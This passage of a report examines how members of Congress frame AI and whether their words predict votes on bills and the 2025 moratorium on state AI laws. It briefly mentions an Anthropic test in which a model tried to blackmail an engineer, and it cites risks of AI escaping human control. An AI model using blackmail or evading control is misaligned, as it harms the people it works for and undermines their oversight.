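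Schiff expects people who use the hashtag to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than Americans in general. About 19% of their tweets matched the innovation list and 5% matched the ethics list, so they were much less interested in ethics than members of Congress had become by 2019.

The main test has four steps.

1. Count the AI tweets that the public and Congress sent in each week. Daily counts would be too small, because on many days Congress sent none.
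2. Convert each count into a change from the week before. Both groups tweeted more about AI as time went on, and any two rising series can look connected when they aren't.
3. Estimate how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when the public sent more.
4. Express the result as the effect of a fairly large rise in public tweeting, one standard deviation, and compare it with an average week for Congress.

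The third step fits the equation

*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*x*ₜ + εₜ,

where *y*ₜ is the number of tweets from Congress in week *t*, *x*ₜ is the number from the public, and εₜ is whatever the public's tweets don't explain. The slope β₁ is the result of interest. An ordinary regression assumes that εₜ in one week is unrelated to εₜ in the next, but a busy week in Congress often spills over. Schiff therefore let each week's error depend on the previous week's, in what statisticians call an ARIMA model.

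| Tweets by Congress | Extra tweets per week | Average week | Rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, Congress tweeted more about AI when the public did, but only for AI tweets overall and those about innovation. The link was far weaker in the other direction, where a rise in tweets from Congress was associated with 2.4% more from the public. More coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with 13.1% more tweets from Congress.

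Schiff offers two possible explanations for the lack of a significant link on ethics. Members may listen to the public only when it brings up what they already want to discuss, or the people tweeting about AI may have been more excited than worried. A third possibility is that there was an effect but too little data to detect it. Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week, so a real effect of 13% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The ethics result therefore doesn't show that the public had no influence. A lack of influence is more plausible for competition, where the estimate is close to zero.

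The percentages also depend on a baseline of 6.66 AI tweets a week, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If members sent 1,477 AI tweets over about 156 weeks, they averaged about 9.5 a week. With that baseline, 1.49 extra tweets is a rise of about 16%, and the innovation figure falls to about 17%. Changing the baseline doesn't affect the p-values.

A more serious problem is that the test compares tweets by the public and Congress from the same week, so it can't show which came first. If a newspaper revealed on a Tuesday that the police had used facial recognition on protesters, both groups might tweet about it by Friday, and the result would look like the public influencing Congress. When Schiff used the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier instead, the effects shrank and were no longer significant.

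He therefore tried a second method, vector autoregression, which predicts each group's count for the current week from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks. The public's earlier tweets accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets and the *Times* accounted for 4% to 5%, while Congress accounted for almost none of the variation in the other two groups' counts. This is better evidence that the public went first, but again only for AI in general and for innovation, not for ethics or competition. Most of the variation in Congress's AI tweets is not explained by either group.

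A third check followed individual members from week to week instead of adding their tweets together. It gave 1.10 extra tweets per week across Congress, close to the first estimate. Schiff repeated it for the 42 members who tweeted about AI most and got 5.45. The two figures can't both be right as they stand, because the 42 are part of Congress, and the other members would have had to tweet less whenever the public tweeted more. The pattern across frames was the same in each version and is probably the most reliable result.

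None of this involves votes, and even if the public can get members to talk about AI, it may not be able to get them to legislate. An earlier study suggests that mentioning ethics was easier than acting on it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 documents that the federal government published or listed as part of its AI strategy between 2016 and 2020. Most endorsed ethical AI in broad terms, but their specific proposals mainly called for more research money, better access to data, more training for technical workers and a response to military threats. Some concrete proposals addressed privacy and transparency, often on the grounds that people will buy more AI products if they trust them, and fewer addressed fairness and inequality.

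### Senators question the AI companies

OpenAI publicly released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and members who had never had to explain AI to constituents now did. By October 2023 they had introduced enough bills for George Washington University's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) to sort them by the kind of risk they addressed. "Near-term" risks included discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and harmful content. "Existential" risks included an AI escaping its data center or human control. The bills seemed to recognize both kinds, but the review called the legislative response scattered. Near-term risks correspond to the harms frame and existential risks to the catastrophe frame, which had barely existed in Congress four years earlier.

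The best-known hearings of the period took place in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of its "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024, which had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and looked for industry ideas that senators then repeated. The study's appendix lists ten of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings under the technology industry, including two professors it also lists under academia.

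Leach found three recurring ideas. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, also called the positive potential "enormous".

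Another theme was that nobody can stop AI. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Several of the subcommittee's witnesses had signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle".

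The last was that American AI carries American values. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party and wanted the United States to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". This was a milder version of the China-race frame than the one that later dominated, since Coons focused on what kind of AI each country would spread rather than which would develop it first.

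Leach concludes that the industry taught senators how to think about AI and so narrowed the kinds of regulation they would consider. The quotations support part of this, since Altman talked about cancer before Blumenthal did. But Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, before William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, used it at the third. Senators and executives may have picked it up from the same newspaper articles.

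Some senators did consider strong rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a license from an independent body before developing the most powerful models. This strict requirement fits the catastrophe frame, and the subcommittee's leaders from both parties supported it, but it never reached the Senate floor.

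A bigger limitation for predicting votes is that Leach chose quotations to represent each theme without counting how often senators expressed it, and every senator quoted on the three themes is a Democrat. The quotations show that Democrats who feared superhuman AI also expected it to cure diseases and thought it unstoppable, but they don't show whether Republicans on the same subcommittee spoke differently.

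### The wording of 204 bills

Heonuk Ha, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, analyzed 204 AI bills introduced from 2021 to 2024 for *When AI Meets AI*, an article in *AI and Society*. He discussed the study in *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast interview. Democrats sponsored about 70% of the bills. The House accounted for 113 and the Senate for 91. Californians introduced 30, more than members from any other state. Ha also looked for bills from before 2021 and found few.

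Ha began with a list of AI bills kept by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, and added information from Congress.gov. He worked with summaries of 50 to 100 words. To find out what the bills were about, he used a technique called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which sorts texts into topics much as Grimmer's model sorted press releases. It treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words, and a text as a mixture of topics. The chance that a randomly chosen word in a bill is *w* is then

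P(*w* | bill) = Σₖ P(*w* | topic *k*) · P(topic *k* | bill).

Suppose "privacy" makes up 3% of the words in a data topic and 0.1% of those in an innovation topic. In a bill that is 80% about data and 20% about innovation, "privacy" should make up 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 2.4% of the words. The program uses the words in all the bills to estimate the topics, and the mix of topics in each bill, that best fit them.

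The researcher has to choose the number of topics and give them names. Ha tried several numbers and settled on five:

- technology and innovation, such as national standards and funding for research programs
- government operations and content, which covers how agencies use AI and what to do about deepfakes and disinformation
- research and education
- data and digital governance, including privacy and the accountability of algorithms
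- healthcare and human services

Both parties wrote bills on all of these. Democrats focused more on public welfare and education, and Republicans on national security, defense and reducing risk. Ha also saw agreement between the parties that AI needed some regulation, mainly to protect personal data and prevent misuse.

He then measured tone by counting words that a standard dictionary labels positive or negative. House bills were more positive than Senate bills, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans'. Ha noted that research on other policy areas often finds Democrats favoring regulation. He suggested that the party difference might arise because many Democrats represent cities whose residents stand to gain from AI, but the study does not test this explanation.

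There are at least two other explanations. First, a bill's tone can differ from its purpose. A bill to "prevent fraud and abuse" contains two negative words although it aims to protect people, and a bill to "improve safety" sounds positive although it may impose strict duties on companies. A party that writes more bills on security threats will score as more negative even if it is friendlier to the industry. Second, the wording may not be the sponsor's. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service write the summaries on Congress.gov in a neutral style. To the extent that Ha relied on those summaries, his tone scores reflect how analysts describe the bills, not how members present them to constituents.

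The Republican sample is also small. Republicans wrote about 30% of the 204 bills, which is roughly 60, or a dozen for each topic, so a few members with a particular interest in defense could move the averages. The study's clearest finding is that Democrats wrote more than twice as many AI bills as Republicans. Republicans send more newsletters, however, so which party appears to care more again depends on the channel.

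### A bipartisan report

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force to seek a common position on AI. It had 12 members from each party, and its co-chairs, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, were both Californians with computer science degrees. The task force published a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national defense.

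The report used nearly all the frames in circulation, including worker training, competition with other countries, deepfakes and civil rights. Well before power bills became a campaign issue, it covered the electricity that data centers use and recommended that the customers who benefit from new power lines and plants bear most of the cost. It favored regulating step by step and leaving most of the work to agencies that already oversee particular industries. It gave arguments for and against preemption, which would stop states from applying their own AI laws, and recommended a study of existing rules.

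Because the report had no legal force, the 24 members could agree to all this without giving anything up. Many recommendations were also for standards, studies or coordination, which members of both parties could support for different reasons. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, said that much of the bipartisanship on AI has since "ground to a halt", according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*.

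### What state legislators clicked on, and how they voted

Studies of members' own messages can't show whether a frame changes what a legislator does, because members choose their frames. To test that, a researcher would have to assign frames at random, and Congress is small for an experiment. In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run a research lab on AI governance at Purdue, tested how frames affect state legislators instead.

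Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank that e-mailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages told a story, one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom the police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral, expert information on the same themes, with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded whether each legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

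Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to respond than those in the control group, and expert information worked about as well. Messages about the economic and geopolitical side of AI drew about as much interest as messages about its social and ethical side, in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

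Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than tweets can provide, and the result counts against the idea that one party had already claimed a frame by 2021. But clicking takes little effort, and in many offices an aide reads the e-mail. The 30% is also relative to the control group's response rate, so if 10% of that group had responded, 13% of the others would have. The experiment measured interest in a subject and didn't track how legislators voted.

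State legislatures had voted on AI by then, and *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* examines 181 of their bills from 2018 to 2022, together with the roll calls on them. Co-author Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado told the Niskanen Center that researchers read every bill and labeled it as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public from AI or maintaining equal opportunity. The label would cover a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names, but not a commission to attract data centers to the state.

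Parinandi and his co-authors found some evidence that Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to support the consumer protection bills. They saw no clear difference between the parties on the remaining bills, which were mostly about economic development. They also found that states were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation was high, and they attribute this to legislators' fear of seeming to ignore workers.

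These results concern the content of bills, not how legislators described AI to voters. They do suggest when members' language could help predict votes. When both parties support a subsidy bill, there is little disagreement to predict. Party already partly predicts votes on bills that restrict companies, so to improve the prediction, a member's frames would have to identify the Republicans who support the restriction or the Democrats who don't.

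### Why Congress left so few recorded votes

Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, used a Georgetown University database to count 147 AI-related laws or parts of laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defense authorization acts and apply to national security.

A recorded vote on one of those acts may reveal little about a member's position on AI. According to Government Technology, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a coordinated federal program of AI research, in 2020 as part of the defense act. President Trump vetoed the whole package over other matters, including legal protections for social media companies and the names of military bases. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. A Republican who voted to override might have wanted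 AI research, a pay raise for soldiers or a chance to defy the president, so the vote isn't a sensible test of that member's tweets about AI.

Two other large bills more closely matched how members talked. The Senate passed the United States Innovation and Competition Act by 68 to 32 in June 2021. It funded semiconductors and research on AI and other technologies, and supporters presented it as an answer to China. A revised version, the CHIPS and Science Act, became law in August 2022 after votes of 64 to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. Both bills combined the innovation and competition frames, and both split Senate Republicans, so a member's words about China might have helped predict votes better than party alone. But most of the money was for chip factories, and many Republicans objected to the cost. The votes therefore test whether the China-race frame predicts votes on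 industrial subsidies, and only indirectly whether it predicts votes on AI.

Bills that dealt only with AI mostly stalled early in the legislative process. According to Government Technology, the usual reasons are that committees receive far more bills than they can consider, party leaders don't push bills they expect to fail, and most bills need some support from the other party. Ha noted that very few of the 204 bills he studied passed. When a committee did act, it often didn't record how each member voted. In June 2024, the House Science Committee approved four research and technology bills by voice vote, Axios reported.

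In the same week the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the AI task force to work out the party's position on AI, in what his spokesperson called a "first step". Swiss legislators' speeches matched their votes best in parties whose leaders put little pressure on them. In mid-2024, Republican leaders in Congress had not yet given members a position on AI. If members' statements ever predicted their AI votes better than party did, they should have done so then, but there were hardly any votes to predict.

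The DEFIANCE Act was as good a candidate for a recorded vote as any. Durbin's bill would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes made of them without their consent, and it had sponsors in both parties. It fit the harms frame and dealt with a subject that members were happy to discuss with constituents. In June 2024 Durbin asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected, which blocked the request. Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, complained in a floor speech that "only one member" had stood in the way.

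Schumer could have scheduled a roll call, but cloture and then the bill itself might have taken days of floor time. In July the sponsors tried unanimous consent again, nobody objected, and the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act about six weeks after blocking it. The House did not take it up before the Congress ended. The Senate's two decisions put on record only the positions of Lummis, the sponsors and the supporters who spoke up.

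## 2025: the race with China and the vote on state AI laws

In 2025 both chambers held recorded votes specifically on AI, which they had hardly ever done before, but the two clearest votes were nearly unanimous. In April the House passed a bill against sexual deepfakes by 409 to 2. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Members' public statements varied far more. Both parties talked about a race with China, a small, mostly Democratic group warned that AI could endanger humanity, and Republicans argued among themselves in June about whether states should be free to regulate AI.

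### A score for every member

*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) assessed where every sitting member stood by having one language model look up their statements and another score them. "zroe1" is the pseudonym of a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have long been interested in the dangers of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

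zroe1 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to collect quotes about AI from each member on the web, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on belief in AGI (how "AGI-pilled" they were), concern about existential risk, and focus on competition with China. zroe1 then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The project cost about $300.

GPT-4o's instructions for the China score described three points on a scale from 0 to 100.

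| Score | Description of the member |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention China when discussing AI, or does not think relations with China are relevant |
| 50 | Cites relations with China, but has other reasons for the position too |
| 100 | Cites relations with China as the only reason, and treats an AI race as a serious concern |

The instructions for existential risk defined the highest scorer as someone who thinks AI is a risk to humanity and not just to the United States, so that fear of China would not raise the score. zroe1 averaged GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking its most likely answer. If the model gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member's score would be 66.

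Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and zroe1 left them out of every plot. These members may differ from the rest. In Grimmer's study, the senators who said least about contested issues were also the kind whose votes are hardest to predict from party.

Belief in AGI was rare and showed no obvious link to ideology. Concern about existential risk also seemed largely unrelated to ideology, though the most worried members were mostly Democrats. Most members of both parties brought up China when they discussed AI, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

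According to zroe1, roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. The list names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and gives a short verdict on each. The verdicts show a sharper party divide than the plots do.

| zroe1's verdict on members who take AGI seriously | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety | 9 | 2 |
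| Somewhat or perhaps worried | 1 | 2 |
| Not clearly worried, or worried mainly about losing to China | 1 | 6 |

The two Republicans in the top row are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The Democrat in the bottom row is Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Some of the members in between are hard to place. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the question now is who will win. He counts as a China-race member because of that conclusion, although most of the Democrats who score as worried have said nothing so gloomy about AI's existence.

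zroe1 acknowledges several weaknesses in the post. Summarizing people's beliefs is subjective, politicians change their minds, and an AI wrote much of the software from loose instructions. Checks of many of the quotes found at least one minor mistake, and spot checks of GPT-4o's scores found them reasonable but noisy. The existential-risk plot also seemed to show more worry at both ideological extremes than in the middle, but zroe1 would not call this a finding. A reader pointed out that polarization alone could produce this pattern, because few members are moderates whatever they think of AI. The shortage of moderates is hidden among the crowded dots for unworried members at the bottom of the chart, but obvious higher up, where the dots are sparse.

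The China scale combines how exclusively a member talks about China with whether the member sees a race, so someone who wants looser rules at home and someone who wants to keep American chips out of China could both score 100. The quotes also come from different years. Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made the list partly because of a podcast he recorded in 2023. And zroe1 gathered the statements after most of the year's votes, so the scores can't be used to forecast those votes. A commenter with experience in policy work added that a politician can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse.

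### The June hearing on AI and China

Members can also use the China-race and catastrophe frames together, as they did at a late June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose title ended with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. The blogger thezvi reviewed the session member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and found that most of the talk was about winning, but that it also included an unusual amount of serious discussion of AGI.

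Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip to warn of a "rogue AI army". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require that such systems follow human values and the law. That week he and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to stop the government from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

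Beall combined both views by describing two races. One is the ordinary contest for economic and military advantage, which a country can win. The other is the race to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which everybody may lose if whoever builds it first can't control it. He wanted to keep competing with China while holding narrow talks on the dangers and on ways to verify any agreement.

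Two Democrats drew nearly opposite lessons from the prospect of superintelligence. Ritchie Torres of New York said the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii called it one of "the largest existential threats" and asked whether a loss of control in any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions to limit the extremes.

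Republicans raised the dangers too. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an Anthropic test in which its model tried to blackmail an engineer. When Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Moran asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety features to airbags, which help sell cars, while Mahnken thought too much emphasis on safety could slow American companies.

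A dictionary method would assign nearly all of these remarks to the China-race frame, because nearly everyone at a hearing about China mentions China. It would have trouble detecting that Torres saw superintelligence as a prize and Tokuda saw it as a threat. Speakers also proposed different remedies, including building faster, testing before release, and a treaty. No vote followed that could show which concern mattered more, because the select committee can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the floor.

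### The Take It Down Act

The harms frame had already led to a recorded vote in April, when the House passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill and led it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate had passed it unanimously on February 13, 2025 (Privacy Daily, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*, 2025), but without a roll call.

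The House did hold a recorded vote, passing the bill 409 to 2 on April 28 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's daily vote log (2025), Republicans voted 207 to 2 for the bill and Democrats 202 to 0. The same day, Speaker Johnson's office (2025) issued a statement praising the bill for protecting "victims of online sexual exploitation" and thanking Melania Trump, who had campaigned for it.

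The statements match the votes, but almost any forecast would, since guessing that every member would vote yes is right for 409 of 411. Most of the objections that might have divided members came from privacy advocates, who feared harm to encrypted services. One of the two members who voted no was Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican whom zroe1 lists as worried only about losing the AI race to China. The link between his view and his vote could easily be a coincidence, especially since the other no came from Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who often votes alone.

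Senator Ted Cruz described AI differently depending on the bill he was promoting. He was the leading author of the Take It Down Act, a law against harms from AI that President Trump signed in May, and he presented it as protection for victims. In June he became the Senate's leading advocate of stopping states from passing their own AI laws, and he presented that as a way to beat China. The share of his releases using each frame would therefore change a good deal between the two months.

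### The moratorium in the House

Trump's main domestic bill of 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, cut taxes and spending and paid for border security. House Republicans added to it a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, approved the text in mid-May. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters at the time that the moratorium was "probably too broad", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

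The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 early on May 22, with one member voting present. According to the House Republican Cloakroom, all the yes votes came from Republicans, while two Republicans and all 212 Democrats voted no. Party alone therefore predicts 427 of the 429 yes and no votes.

The House members on zroe1's list voted by party, however they described AI. All seven Republicans voted yes, including Guthrie, who talked about winning the race, and Moran, who also worried about safety. All seven Democrats voted no. Johnson and Dunn, who sounded uneasy at the June hearing, had also voted yes a month earlier. These votes don't show whether a member wanted states to regulate AI, because the members were also voting on taxes, Medicaid and the border.

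One Republican, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, posted on June 3 that she had not known about the moratorium, which took up two pages, and "would have voted NO" if she had. The Washington Examiner reported that Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill. MeriTalk, a website on government technology, quoted her saying she thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. She promised to oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

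Speaker Johnson wanted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, quotes him as saying in an interview that heavy regulation by Democratic states could leave the country "in a compromised position against our enemies, China and others". Greene accepted that the aim was to compete with China but thought it was irresponsible to do so by destroying federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. She also said that AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". Her argument is partly about catastrophe but mostly about states' rights, which is not one of the usual AI frames. A researcher who counted only those frames would miss one of the main reasons Republicans gave for opposing the moratorium.

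### What senators said in June

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had to rewrite the provision to comply with Senate rules. A budget reconciliation bill can pass with a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule everything in it must affect the federal budget. Cruz replaced the outright ban with a requirement that states stop regulating AI for ten years if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell argued that the wording put all $42 billion of an existing broadband program at risk, which Cruz denied.

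Cruz argued for the provision on grounds of competition and growth. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, it "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race" by encouraging investment and sparing companies conflicting state laws. In the same release, Cruz asked colleagues to back an investment in "American innovation and jobs". He pointed out that states could still enforce general laws on privacy and children's safety.

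Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had made the opposite case on the Senate floor on June 3. He said states might no longer be able to stop weight-loss advertisements aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that wrongly deny medical care to old people, or biased hiring software. He accused Republicans of choosing "Big Tech over kids, families, seniors, and disadvantaged communities", and said he would raise a point of order under the Byrd Rule.

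The Congressional Record's transcript *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) attributes a speech by Senator Markey to Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat. The wording closely follows the excerpt in *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), from Markey's office, and the speaker claims to have written the AI Civil Rights Act, which is Markey's bill. A program that matched speeches to votes by the printed name would link Markey's speech to Merkley's votes. The mistake is harmless here because the two senators vote alike, but it would matter for senators from different wings of a party.

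Four senators left enough of a trail to compare their words in June with what they did on July 1.

**Maria Cantwell** first called the House text probably too broad, then campaigned against the provision. She held a roundtable on June 18 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of their two states. On June 25 she objected that new wording held broadband money "hostage". She and Markey filed an amendment to strike the provision on June 30, and she then filed the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Her vote was consistent with both her statements and her party's position.

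Josh Hawley went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and promised to get the moratorium out of the bill or come back with another bill to do it. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that Hawley also signed Blackburn's letter to the majority leader, John Thune, opposing the provision. His words predicted his vote better than his party did, since Republican leaders in both chambers and the White House initially backed the moratorium.

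**Marsha Blackburn** talked about harms throughout, but she changed her position on the moratorium twice. After opposing it for weeks, she negotiated a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and tried to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Cantwell said it "does nothing to protect kids or consumers". On Monday night Blackburn backed out, citing problems with the language, and joined Cantwell to strike the entire moratorium. After the vote, her office's release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), warned that the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She could have defended the compromise in nearly the same words, as a deal that protected children and musicians, which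 is how Cruz defended it.

Shortly before the vote, Ted Cruz said that anyone who voted to strip the provision should buy a T-shirt declaring support for the "DEI speech police", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He also predicted that few Republicans would want to defy Trump, but he then voted to strip the provision himself.

### Ninety-nine to one

The Senate voted on the matter during an all-night session on amendments. According to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. on July 1. Voting on Blackburn's amendment started five minutes later, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted it, 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

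Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that Cruz told colleagues the compromise could have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz blamed its failure on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress against the provision.

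Statements from the week before forecast the result, at least roughly. Transformer counted Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky as opponents, Rick Scott of Florida, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota as dissatisfied, and Jim Banks of Indiana and John Curtis of Utah as unsure. Most of the 47 Democrats already supported the amendment. If all 47 and the first six Republicans voted for it, it would have 53 votes, enough to pass.

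The final tally was 46 votes higher. A few of those extra senators may have privately opposed the provision all along, but others probably saw that it was lost and didn't want to be on record defending the technology industry against children's safety groups. Their votes don't show which senators were in which group. Cruz, who wanted the moratorium, voted the same way as Markey, who had attacked it on the Senate floor. All seven senators on zroe1's list also voted yes, including Hawley, who fears for humanity, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who is listed as worried only about China. A roll call on the five-year compromise would have been a far better test of whether senators' statements predict their votes, but Cruz withdrew the compromise.

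Tillis's vote is also hard to interpret. He had just announced that he would not run again, and told reporters this left him free "to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That helps explain why he could vote alone, but not why he wanted to keep the provision. He voted against the whole bill later that morning.

The Senate passed the bill the same day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Tillis, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine were the only Republicans opposed. The House agreed to the Senate's version in early July by 218 to 214, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2025). Greene voted for it now that the moratorium was gone, as she had said she would.

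Opponents of the moratorium could still describe AI as a race with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the provision, said in Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* that all conservatives want to beat China but have "different prescriptions for doing so". The two groups of Republicans differed more in their distrust of large technology companies, which many Republicans accuse of having censored conservatives. That suggests a researcher looking for Republicans likely to defect should count attacks on "Big Tech" before mentions of China.

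Blackburn's case also shows the difficulty of using explanations written after a vote. On July 7, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) told constituents that it was "easy to see why" senators of both parties had united, and discussed the ELVIS Act, copied voices and sexual images of children. She didn't mention the compromise she had negotiated nine days earlier. A model trained on that article would associate language about harms with opposition to preemption, without any information about how close she had come to accepting a shorter version.

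### Chips for China

The race with China could also be a reason to restrict what American companies sell there. At the June hearing Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi both asked about smuggled chips, and Clark agreed that export controls should be tighter. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, instead praised the Trump administration for relaxing the Biden administration's limits on exports. Members on both sides thought their position would help the United States win.

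Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the main chip provision of 2025, the GAIN AI Act. It would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense authorization bill, which passed in October by 77 to 20. As with the 2020 veto override, the vote on the whole bill doesn't show what each senator thought of the provision.

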